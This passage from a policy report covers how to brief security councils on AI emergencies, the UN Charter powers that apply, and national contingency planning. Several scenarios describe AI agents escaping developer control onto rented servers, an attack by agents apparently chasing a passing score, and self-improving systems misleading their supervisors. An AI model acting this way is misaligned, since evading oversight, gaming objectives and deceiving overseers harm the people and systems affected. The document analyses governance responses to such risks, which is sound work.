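| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
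| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale helps only readers who know it. Some of its bands are also wide, since "unlikely" covers both a one-in-five chance and a nearly even one.

The bottom of the scale is poorly suited to catastrophes. It has no term for probabilities below 1%, and it has the same term for 1% and 5%, although a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has an expected cost of $10 billion at 1% and $50 billion at 5%. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that AI might come to operate irreversibly outside anyone's control, and that governments should plan for such possibilities "even if their probability is small". One ambassador might have taken "small" to mean 10% and another to mean one in a million.

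A probability also needs a stated time period. A 5% chance of a break-in each week means about a 40% chance of at least one over ten weeks, if the risk stays the same and one week doesn't affect the next. A minister who hears "5%" and assumes it covers the whole year would badly underestimate the danger.

Numbers also help at the UN because 30% means the same in all six official languages. Names are more easily garbled, and in the UN's automatic transcript of the 2025 debate, Yoshua Bengio appears as "Joshua Vencio". This is one reason to hand out a written text.

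### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that something will happen. Confidence describes how good the evidence is for an estimate of that chance. An analyst who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, she might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because ten tosses could change her mind.

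Readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely", so ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Another mistake is to give a confidence level with no likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* points this out in a US estimate that judged "with high confidence" that Iran would be unable to make enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The failed Iraq estimate of 2002 used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty.

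Low confidence in an estimate matters most to a council when better evidence is coming. If a laboratory will hand over its records tonight, an estimate of 30% could become 5% or 80% tomorrow, so a short delay may be worth it. The council may as well decide based on the 30% estimate if nobody expects new evidence.

### Do officials read numbers better than words?

Intelligence agencies have often been wary of stating probabilities as percentages. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried it in two of its main report series in 1976, but by 2015 it was telling its analysts that it did not condone the practice. Critics fear that a figure such as 65% looks more scientific than it is and will make leaders too ready to act.

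Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 officials at two US military colleges, most of them officers at about the rank of colonel, and on people recruited online. Participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces. A random subset saw the chances in words, and the rest saw percentages. They rated their support for each proposal from 1 to 7.

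| Group | Support with numbers, compared with words |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, all three proposals | 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance |
| 199 officials, hostage rescue only | 0.81 points lower |
| 1,458 people online, all three proposals | 0.45 points lower |

Contrary to what critics feared, numbers made readers more cautious or made little difference. In the second group, numbers also made officials more willing to wait for more information, with an average rating of 4.11, compared with 3.14 without them. But the first group's overall result means a council shouldn't expect percentages to change every decision.

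Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect, but the hostage proposal suggests one explanation. One version said it was "likely" that the hostages were at the site and, if they were, "very likely" that troops could bring them out alive, which sounds encouraging. The other version gave these chances as 65% and 80%. A reader who multiplies them finds that the rescue had only a 52% chance of success.

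Writing in numbers is harder. In a second experiment, officials estimated the chances that 35 statements were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Giving a false statement a 90% chance scores 0.81, and giving it 70% scores 0.49. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used words, mostly because they chose more extreme values. Among the more accurate half of officials, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

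Training might fix much of this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Better wording also helps. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) built scales of probability words from what people take the words to mean, and readers understood these better than the official American and British intelligence scales. A brief can also pair a word with a number, as in "unlikely (about 25%)".

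None of the proposals in the 2017 experiments involved AI, and a head of government in a real crisis may read a briefing differently from a colonel taking a course. Stating probabilities as numbers doesn't remove disagreement. Before the 2011 raid, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the hiding place at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later described it as "a 55-45 situation".

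### The parts of a brief

A brief for a council needs to cover seven things, and most of them fit in two sentences.

- **The judgement** comes first, with its likelihood and the period it covers.
- **The basis** tells readers who observed what, and which claims somebody has checked independently.
- **The dissent** names the agency that disagrees, with its number and its reason. The gap between 60% and 40% on bin Laden matters less than whether the two sides had seen the same evidence.
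- **The time available** runs until the last moment at which a decision still helps, which may come well before the harm.
- **The decision wanted** names an action, the body that will carry it out and a deadline.
- **The cost of waiting** includes whatever gets worse in the meantime, set against what officials expect to learn.
- **The cost of a false alarm** covers the people whom the action would harm for nothing.

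Speakers in public debates often leave vague what decision they want. Altman asked the Council for common standards for frontier AI, but in Xinhua's account he didn't say who should write them or by when. That may be enough for a speech, but in an emergency, ministers given such a vague request would spend the meeting working out what they were supposed to approve.

Readers can use the costs to work out how sure they need to be before acting. Suppose an action costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the warning is right. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability that the warning is right is above *C*/*L*. If *C* is much smaller than *L*, acting can therefore make sense even when the danger is unlikely. The rule assumes that the action works and that somebody can estimate *C* and *L*, which is difficult when the loss includes lives.

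### One report, two briefs

Suppose that Corvane, a fictional laboratory, tells its government that some of its agents are running on outside servers. An official in a hurry might send the national security council this:

> **Urgent: rogue AI escape at Corvane**
>
> Corvane's most advanced AI has escaped and is spreading across the internet. Experts are highly confident that it may be trying to avoid shutdown. Multiple sources confirm activity on outside servers, and there is a real possibility of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Some analysts take a different view. Corvane says it is cooperating fully. The situation is moving fast, and ministers may wish to consider all available options.

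A better brief on the same facts might read:

> **Corvane's agents on outside servers: position at 11:00 on Friday**
>
> *Judgement:* Corvane's AI agents are very likely (about 90%) still running on rented servers that the company does not control. They are unlikely (about 25%) to break into anyone's systems in the next 48 hours.
>
> *Basis:* Corvane's logs show its agents renting 40 servers from two hosting companies since Tuesday. One hosting company's own records confirm 26 of them. We have high confidence in the first judgement but low confidence in the second, because we have read only six hours of logs.
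>
> *Dissent:* The AI security institute puts the risk of a break-in at about 50%, because the agents hold working passwords for a hospital supplier.
>
> *Time:* The agents are renting about ten more servers a day. Both hosting companies can disconnect them within two hours.
>
> *Decision wanted by 13:00:* We ask you to authorise the cyber agency to have both companies copy the 40 servers and then disconnect them.
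>
> *If we wait until Saturday:* We will have read the remaining logs, but the agents will probably have ten more servers, perhaps with companies we have not identified.
>
> *If the alarm is false:* About 300 other customers will lose service for a day, at a cost of about €2 million. A break-in would cost about €40 million.
>
> *Warning signs:* We would change our view if the agents used the passwords or if we could not find one of their rented servers.

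The first brief presents inferences about the AI's motives as fact when it uses "escaped" and "trying to avoid shutdown". The second brief reports that agents rented servers, which the hosting company's records can confirm or refute. "Highly confident that it may" is almost impossible to prove wrong, because nearly anything may be true. The "multiple sources" could be Corvane and two newspapers quoting Corvane.

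The line "Some analysts take a different view" in the first brief leaves out the most useful fact in the file. The institute thinks a break-in is twice as likely as the cyber agency does, and it has a specific reason that ministers can ask about. The first brief also contains no proposal for ministers to approve.

The second brief lets ministers work out whether to disconnect the servers. Disconnecting them costs €2 million and could prevent a loss of €40 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 5%. If disconnecting prevented only half of possible break-ins, the threshold would be 10%. Both agencies' estimates are well above that, so ministers can act without deciding which agency is right. If the servers also ran a payment system and disconnecting them cost €15 million, the threshold would be about 38% even if disconnecting always worked. The agencies' disagreement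 would then matter, and waiting for the logs might be better.

The second brief has weaknesses too. "About 25%" is still a judgement by a few tired people, and the €40 million figure leaves out any harm to patients if the agents got into the hospital supplier. But ministers can see where the numbers come from and challenge them.

### Does the security label do harm?

Some people object to bringing AI to a security council at all, because once leaders describe something as a security threat, they find it easier to justify secrecy, emergency powers and military responses, and other countries start to look like enemies instead of partners. Political scientists call this process securitisation.

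China offers some evidence for this worry. In a September 2026 article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for tighter control of AI to protect political stability and to compete militarily with countries such as the United States. He named American models among the new threats, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. China's foreign ministry meanwhile complained that Western "threat narratives" made it harder for countries to cooperate on AI, though the complaint applies about as much to Chen's article as to American statements.

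Secrecy also has practical drawbacks. Other companies could learn from the July attack because Hugging Face published an account within days of shutting the agents out. If a security agency had classified the records, other hosting companies might not have known what to look for. Security Council Report noted that at the UN in 2025, some Council members preferred to discuss AI in the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia worried about pre-empting talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons. Delangue's warning against "fear-based narratives", quoted in dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), supports the same objection.

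The usual reply is that only security bodies can act quickly. They have staff on duty at night, can read secret reports, and can get several departments to act at once. In the Corvane case, an economics ministry might need until Monday to find out which of its officials was responsible.

Bodies other than security councils can also act quickly. China's aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a day after the type's second fatal crash in March 2019. On AI, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would watch the technology "closely through the Department of Justice", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for urgent action on AI, but on the basis of human rights law. The aviation regulator, however, could act in a day because it already had the legal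 power and knew which airlines to order. Few countries have an equivalent for AI, so for now a security council may be the only body that can decide the same afternoon.

The people who write the brief can limit the damage. They can keep sources secret without hiding that the incident happened, describe what the agents did instead of stressing which country built them, and propose an end date for any emergency measure. They can also put civilians in charge where possible. The Corvane brief, for example, asks for a cyber agency and two hosting companies and doesn't mention the armed forces. It is harder to stop a council that has handled one AI emergency from taking over the rest of AI policy, including who may buy chips and what researchers may publish. Those decisions can usually wait for a parliament to debate them in public.

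## What the UN Security Council could decide

The Security Council can take only the decisions that the UN Charter allows. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) calls the Charter technology-neutral, because its main rules on peace and security concern effects, whatever the means. If an AI agent shut down a country's power grid, the Council could respond as it would to human saboteurs, provided at least nine members voted in favour and no permanent member vetoed the decision.

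### The powers, from an inquiry to force

Suppose the California developer's agents have also reached a large data centre in a third country whose government refuses to switch them off.

The mildest step is an investigation. Article 34 of the United Nations Charter lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might cause friction between states, to find out whether it is likely to endanger peace. Investigators could ask the developer for its logs, the data centre for its rental records and the governments for what they knew. The Charter binds states, so a company that refused would answer to its own government. A permanent member can normally veto an investigation. In 1959 the Council overcame a Soviet vote against a fact-finding group on Laos by treating the group as a subsidiary body, which made the vote procedural and so exempt from the veto. If members tried this against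 the United States or China today, they would probably spend the first days arguing about procedure.

A permanent member can also end a successful investigation by vetoing its renewal. In August 2015, all fifteen Council members voted to create a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia vetoed the extension of the team's mandate, which ended in November 2017.

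Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter they think may threaten peace. Under the Council's rules, its president must then call a meeting, but members don't have to decide anything. Guterres used the article over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire. For AI, the article would be most useful when no government wants to accuse the United States or China in public. Engineers at a laboratory, or a small state whose hospital networks an AI agent had entered, could take their evidence to the Secretary-General privately. The Secretary-General might hesitate too, since any permanent member can veto their reappointment. Yeni Şafak reports that the next five-year term begins on 1 January 2027, so a new Secretary-General will decide whether to use the article for AI.

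Under Article 39, the Council can find that a situation is a threat to the peace. Security Council Report calls this more a political judgement than a legal one, and the Council has made such findings about events that involved no fighting, such as the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The finding alone would change little for the developer or the data centre. It would matter more to the government refusing to act, because the Charter bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs except when the Council takes enforcement measures.

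Under Article 40 of the UN Charter, the Council can call for provisional measures before imposing anything, without prejudging anyone's rights or claims. For example, it could ask the third country to suspend the agents' workloads for 14 days and preserve the logs. A government could comply without admitting fault, which is useful while responsibility is still unclear.

Article 41 covers sanctions. Its examples include interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and Security Council Report notes that this wording gives some support for measures against digital networks. The Council could order states to cut the data centre's internet links, freeze a company's assets, or stop selling advanced chips to the country that hosts it. Chips already installed would keep running, so a ban on sales would have no effect in the first week.

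Existing sanctions suggest how much work it takes to administer them. The committee on Islamic State and Al-Qaida lists 252 individuals and 89 entities, according to the United Nations' *Terror Threat Becoming More Complex as Extremists Harness New Technologies*. In 2025 the committee approved 19 of 32 requests for exemptions from travel bans. Sanctions on a data centre would also need exemptions within hours, because the same building might store a hospital's records.

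Article 42 allows force if other measures would be inadequate. The Council has no army, because states never concluded the agreements to supply troops that the Charter provides for, so it authorises willing states to act, as it did against Iraq in 1990. They could seize the data centre or bomb it. Bombing would be pointless if the agents had copies elsewhere, and it would destroy the evidence. The article refers to "air, sea, or land forces", but some argue that its purpose also covers cyber operations. Deleting the agents remotely would do far less damage than a missile, although the host country might still see it as an attack. The Council could not authorise force against a permanent member, because that member would veto it.

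### Why an AI incident fits these powers badly

Sanctions and threats work by affecting something the target wants. A travel ban would not have deterred the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, which seem to have been aiming for a passing score. The Council can instead press the developer or the host government, but it has to identify them first. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

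The developer will usually be a private company. To hold a state responsible for a cyber operation, others must show that the state controlled, funded or supported the people behind it, or at least knew about the activity on its territory and tolerated it. Nothing published suggests that the US government knew of the July attack while it was happening. But once a developer has told its government that agents have escaped its control, a government that lets them keep running begins to look as if it tolerates the activity. This creates a bad incentive, because officials are in a safer legal position if they never ask a laboratory what its agents are doing.

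Cyberattacks are hard to attribute even when the hackers are human, because the evidence is spread across several countries and tracing an attack to a particular machine doesn't establish who ordered it. With AI, a government could also release agents on purpose and call it a laboratory accident. The victim's server logs might look the same in both cases, and the records that could show whether the release was deliberate would be inside the accused country.

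The Council also has few people who could read those records. It has no standing agenda item on AI and receives no regular reports on it, so discussion depends on a member taking an interest. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings specifically on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal.

The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, and either can veto any binding resolution. A resolution against a developer in a smaller country would be much more likely to pass, and other governments would be right to call that unfair.

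### Five gaps and the case for old tools

*Aware but Unwired: The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identifies five gaps between the Council and AI. It argues for adapting existing tools, because a new committee or agenda item would need an agreement among the permanent members that doesn't exist. The table pairs each gap with the proposal that fits it best. The last column applies that proposal to an incident involving frontier AI, a narrower subject than the report's.

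| Gap | Proposed adaptation | Possible use in a frontier AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| No structured access to technical expertise | Recurring briefings on AI | Ambassadors would know the basic terms before an emergency |
| AI often missing from work on particular countries | AI risks in every relevant country analysis | A report on a war could record that agents had attacked aid agencies |
| Weak means of attributing responsibility | More use of the Council's expert groups | Experts who already trace weapons could also collect server records |
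| No clear view of when AI threatens the peace | Clarifying how Article 39 applies | Members could discuss examples before anyone stands accused |
| Little use of AI in the Council's own work | AI tools for prevention and peace operations | Very little, though staff would learn how such systems fail |

The Center thinks the Council mostly has the machinery but lacks the political will to adapt it. Recent experience supports this. Early drafts of the October 2024 statement on science mentioned early warning, conflict prevention and peace operations, but one member had the passage removed, according to Security Council Report. Attempts to get regular analysis from the Secretary-General also failed. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security, and the Stimson Center lists only France, Denmark and Greece as joining, for a total of four of the Council's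 fifteen members.

The informal expert group Latvia and Greece set up is an adaptation of this kind. Security Council Report recommended something very similar in March 2026, and the group met in November, so small changes can happen within a year.

The changes that are easiest to agree on help least with loss of control. Permanent members can readily agree to use AI in peacekeeping, which the Center also considers the least contested place to begin. Clarifying Article 39 would matter far more in an emergency, but it could backfire. If members negotiated a list of AI events that threaten the peace, countries with AI laboratories would try to exclude the kinds of accidents their own laboratories might cause, and the Council might end up with less freedom to act than it has now.

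The Center also values the debates themselves, because an idea that states keep repeating, such as "meaningful human control", becomes harder to oppose and may eventually become international law. That is plausible over decades, but customary law depends on what states do as well as what they say, and some states that use the phrase are building autonomous weapons.

### What earlier decisions show

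The Council has broadened what it treats as a threat several times since 2001. The four resolutions below all passed unanimously. The delays are measured from different kinds of events, which limits how well they can be compared.

| Decision | Adopted | Delay | Vote | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373, terrorism | 28 September 2001 | 17 days after the attacks of 11 September | 15–0 | Ordered all states to outlaw terrorist financing and freeze terrorists' assets |
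| Resolution 1540, weapons of mass destruction and non-state groups | 28 April 2004 | 218 days after the United States proposed it | 15–0 | Ordered all states to pass laws and control dangerous materials |
| Resolution 2177, Ebola | 18 September 2014 | 41 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency | 15–0 | Found a threat to the peace and called for aid and open borders |
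| Resolution 2532, COVID-19 | 1 July 2020 | 112 days after the WHO called it a pandemic | 15–0 | Demanded ceasefires, with a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days |
| Climate draft | Vetoed on 13 December 2021 | More than 14 years after the Council's first climate debate | 12–2, China abstaining | Would have asked the Secretary-General to report on climate risks to security |

Resolution 1373 passed quickly because the United States, a permanent member, had been attacked, wrote the draft and had the other members' sympathy. Russia and China were also fighting armed groups that they called terrorists, so the new duties served their interests. The text never defined terrorism, which saved weeks of argument and later let governments use it against their critics. The Council can act even faster when it imposes no duties. It condemned the 11 September attacks the next day.

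No single disaster prompted Resolution 1540. President George W. Bush proposed the idea to the General Assembly in September 2003. A few months later, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, which made the danger hard to deny. The five permanent members worked on the draft among themselves before the elected members had any real influence over it. China voted in favour after getting a reference to intercepting ships removed. Agreement was easier because the resolution targeted non-state groups and did not affect the permanent members' own arsenals.

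The governments of the countries affected by Ebola were asking for help, and no one was accused of wrongdoing. The draft resolution had 134 co-sponsors. The Council acted 41 days after the WHO declared an emergency in August 2014, but almost six months after the WHO announced the outbreak in March.

COVID-19 spread much further than Ebola, and the Council took longer to respond to it, mainly because the United States and China quarrelled over whether the resolution should mention the WHO, which the final version left out. The Council had called Ebola a threat to peace and security, but it made the weaker finding that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" them.

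Ireland and Niger's draft resolution on climate had 113 co-sponsors and imposed no sanctions. Russia vetoed it, arguing that it would turn a scientific and economic matter into a political one, and India voted against it because it wanted the subject left to the UN's climate talks. But in 2017 Russia had voted for a resolution on the Lake Chad region that recognised the effects of climate change there. This supports the Center's advice to bring AI into work on particular countries, since a government may accept a sentence about one region and reject the same idea as a general principle.

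An AI incident could resemble any of these cases. If criminals used a model to attack power stations in America, China and Russia, the Council might respond as it did in 2001. But if an American laboratory's AI agents damaged Chinese hospitals, the two governments would argue about blame, as they did over COVID-19. A general warning about future systems is closest to the climate draft.

### Set against the speed of AI

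No international body has the job of declaring an AI emergency, so it isn't clear from what date the Council's response time would be measured. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack. The Council met 64 days later and did not agree on a text.

The next table shows how far AI could advance during delays as long as those above. The middle columns give the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete, under the fastest and slowest trends discussed earlier. The last column is for a scenario in which AI progress has become ten times faster.

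| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Advance at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 1.14 times | 1.06 times | About 6 months' worth |
| 41 days | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | About 13 months' worth |
| 112 days | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | About 3 years' worth |
| 218 days | 5.5 times | 2 times | About 6 years' worth |

At today's pace, the technology would change little before the Council acted, if it moved as quickly as it did in 2001 or 2014. But an incident could be over by then, as OpenAI's agents finished their attack in three days. During an intelligence explosion, a negotiation as long as the one for resolution 1540 would produce rules for systems that were years out of date.

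States would also need time to carry out a resolution after the Council adopted it. Resolution 1540 gave them six months to report what they had done. Two years after its adoption, 129 had reported and 62 had not. If members began negotiating an AI version in December 2026 and kept to the same timetable, they would adopt it in July 2027 and the first reports would be due in January 2028. Amodei's "country of geniuses" could exist by then. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right about 2050, seven months of negotiation would hardly matter, and the Council could wait for better evidence about what to control. Such a resolution therefore makes sense as preparation, but the case for starting soon depends on giving at least some weight to forecasts that advanced AI is only a few years away.

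### An AI resolution modelled on 1540

Resolution 1540 is the most useful model because it deals with dangerous technology in private hands and works through each country's own laws. An AI version might require every state to do the following.

1. Make it a crime to use AI to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or to knowingly release AI agents that nobody can stop.
2. Know which companies on its territory develop frontier AI, and require them to test their models, protect them from theft and keep records of what their agents do.
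3. Give a named authority the legal power to make any data centre on its territory suspend a workload and preserve the evidence.
4. Tell other affected states about a serious incident within a set time.
5. Report to a committee of the Council within six months, and offer or request technical help.

The resolution should also specify its limits. Resolution 1540 states that its obligations don't alter existing weapons treaties, and its committee initially had a mandate of only two years. A resolution on AI could exclude military systems, as Russia's draft in the General Assembly does, according to Sputnik. That would leave a large gap in coverage, but the Council probably wouldn't adopt a resolution without the exclusion.

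In the California case, the third duty would help most. Brazil would already have an official who could order the servers shut down, and the third country's refusal would break a binding decision of the Council. The fourth duty would have mattered to Australia, which waited 54 days to hear from OpenAI. None of the duties would have stopped OpenAI's staff from overlooking the warning signs in June.

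The second duty would be harder to write than anything in resolution 1540. Inspectors can recognise enriched uranium, and the amount needed for a bomb doesn't fall every year. A drafter might define frontier AI by the computing power used to train a model. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse reported, then after two years a company could match a model trained at the threshold with a ninth of the computing power. The committee would need permission to update the definition. Since the Council's committees normally decide by consensus, one member could block an update.

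The term "non-state actor" is also a problem. Resolution 1540 uses it for people and groups acting without a state's lawful authority. Frontier laboratories are private but usually operate legally, so a resolution that copied this definition might cover a terrorist using AI but not a company like OpenAI.

The AI committee also could not easily check what states told it. The United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026) describes how the Council's counter-terrorism staff visit countries and give each one tailored advice. The committee they serve counted eight visits in 2025. At that rate, visiting all 193 UN members would take about 24 years. An AI committee could begin with the few countries that have frontier laboratories, but the two most important could refuse to let it in.

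### Would the permanent members let it pass?

The United States would object first. Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reported, and Kratsios said much the same in the Council the next day. Supporters could answer that resolution 1540 was an American idea, that it created no regulator, and that it made other countries adopt controls the United States already wanted. But this time the heaviest duties would fall on American companies, and a committee that includes China and Russia would read the reports. Washington would probably veto the second duty. It might accept the first and third, which would mostly require other countries to catch criminals and switch off stolen or runaway agents. American policy can also change quickly. The Stimson Center noted that the rejection of global governance in September 2025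 differed in tone from the debate the United States had hosted less than a year earlier.

China might support binding rules in principle but object to their contents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping, visiting Washington in September, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But the Geneva Graduate Institute interprets China's refusal to endorse a 2024 plan on military AI as reluctance to accept formal limits. A duty to protect models from theft could make it illegal to publish them for download, as many Chinese companies do. Beijing would also suspect that the United States meant to use the resolution to justify its restrictions on chips. Drafters could state that the text doesn't authorise trade restrictions, much as they dropped the reference to ships in 2004. An exemption for open models would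 be a bigger concession, since nobody can recall a model once it has been published.

Russia would repeat its 2025 argument that work in the Council duplicates the talks on autonomous weapons and cyber security. The argument has some force against general rules, but less against a power to stop a workload in an emergency, which neither of those talks was set up to provide. Russia also has fewer frontier developers to protect, so it could use its vote to bargain over something else. Technical help for poorer countries might win over some of the governments that supported Russia's own draft on AI. A veto would then be more embarrassing for Russia, because the General Assembly has met to debate every veto since 2022 and Russia would have to defend its vote in front of those governments.

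Several countries without a veto criticised resolution 1540 because it let the Security Council's fifteen members make law for every state. They would object to a similar resolution on AI for the same reason, especially since most of them import the technology.

The full text would therefore almost certainly fail today, and the duty most likely to survive is the ban on using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Much of that ban already exists. Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw the making of biological weapons by non-state groups, whatever tools they use, and its committee has a mandate until November 2032. The committee could ask governments how they apply those laws to AI, perhaps during the full review due at the end of 2027. This would not require a new resolution, but it would cover only misuse, not an AI agent that escaped by accident.

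## Building and testing a national contingency plan

National governments have to carry out whatever the Security Council decides, and in a fast incident they will have to act before it decides anything. A contingency plan settles in advance who acts, what signs trigger action, and what powers and resources are available. Chan and colleagues want governments to keep such plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including those that cause mass job losses, instability between states or a loss of control. Most emergency planning starts from a ranked list of risks, and rapid AI progress doesn't fit well on such a list.

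### Why risk registers handle rapid AI progress badly

The United Kingdom is a good case to study because it publishes so much. It releases a public version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment, most recently in July as the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026). According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), the register covers 95 risks. Officials place each one on a grid, with impact scored from 1 to 5 and likelihood in five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

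The grid works only if someone can estimate a likelihood. Suppose one expert gives a disaster caused by runaway AI agents a 0.1% chance over five years, which belongs in the bottom band, and another gives it 30%, which belongs in the top band. Their average, about 15%, falls in a band that matches neither estimate.

Officials also plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. This is sensible for floods, because engineers have long records and the extremes are rare. With AI, nobody knows how rare the extremes are, and they could account for most of the expected damage. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British assessment excludes emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, although some forecasts put severe AI risks well above that threshold.

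They also criticise its two-year horizon. The government's guide applies that horizon only to malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and uses five years for accidents and natural hazards, so an accidental escape of AI agents would presumably get the longer period. The botnet that Amodei warns of within 6 to 12 months would fall within both periods. Short horizons are a bigger problem for slow preparations, such as building a team that can test frontier models, because the work might have to start on the day the danger comes within the horizon.

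The biggest problem is probably that the guide classes AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It defines acute risks as sudden events and chronic risks, of which the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) counts 26, as ones that "gradually erode" the economy, security or way of life. The chronic category suits AI's effect on jobs or on trust in the news, but not a swarm of agents that breaks into a company's servers over a weekend. When a parliamentarian asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss of control, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026). He added that the technology department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios.

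The register's approach can reasonably be defended, but it leaves a gap. Departments must show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen sudden events, and the government prepares for consequences that many risks share. If AI agents caused a blackout, hospitals would start the same generators as after a storm. But unlike a storm, the agents might not stop by themselves, and a blackout plan gives nobody the means to find and stop them while they are still attacking the grid.

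Britain's pandemic planning fit one scenario too closely. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the Cabinet Office concedes in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that the worst-case pandemic scenario was based on influenza. Mengesha and colleagues argue that planners therefore failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, which made the response ineffective. "Ineffective" is a little too strong, because the stockpiled masks were still useful, although the antiviral drugs bought for influenza did nothing against a coronavirus. The Cabinet Office has since widened its planning to all five routes by which diseases spread, and from 2027 it intends to apply the lessons of a review that considers several scenarios for each risk.

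### Planning from capabilities

In capability-based planning, planners imagine many crises, ask what a government would have to be able to do in each, and look for abilities that would help in most of them. A response capability is one of these abilities, such as being able to order a data centre to stop a workload. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers have used related methods for years.

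Mengesha and colleagues, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, applied the method to AI in the summer of 2026. They chose four classes of threat and described each with three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
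| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use the AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

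Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations, and the planners look for a scenario to match each one. In one loss-of-control combination, a single company's agents damage a port before self-improvement has begun. In another, self-improving systems at dozens of companies quietly mislead the people who supervise them. A planner who relied on the news would think of the damaged port but might never consider the second case.

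Four classes should yield 32 scenarios, but the paper gives its total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The even spread guards against a mistake that American planners made in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which made the list of capabilities lopsided. The library still leans towards disasters, because Mengesha and colleagues preferred the more severe scenario when several fitted the same combination.

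They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployment", which means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. Raters judge every capability in every scenario on five points:

- **Applicability (A):** does the scenario create a need for it?
- **Deployability (D):** could a competent government do it in time without special preparation?
- **Necessity (N):** would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?
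- **Effectiveness (E):** does it change the outcome negligibly (1), partly (2) or decisively (3)?
- **Externalities (X):** are its side effects low (1), significant (2) or severe (3)?

The answers depend heavily on when the government acts, so the raters go through each scenario step by step until three conditions hold: the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know and agree that it should act, and the action could reach its target. On the first day of the July attack, for example, a power to shut down the agents would have looked very effective, but no official would have known whom to order because OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own.

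### The no-regret rule

Once the ratings exist, a government can apply whatever rule suits its aims. The no-regret rule favours capabilities that help in many futures at a tolerable cost to others. For a capability *c*, the score is

*R(c) = the number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2*

Planners count the scenarios in which the capability is needed, helps at least partly, and has no severe side effects. The ratings in this table are invented.

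| Capability | Runaway agents on rented servers | Virus designed with AI | AI attack on the power grid | Company pressures ministers with a secret model | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
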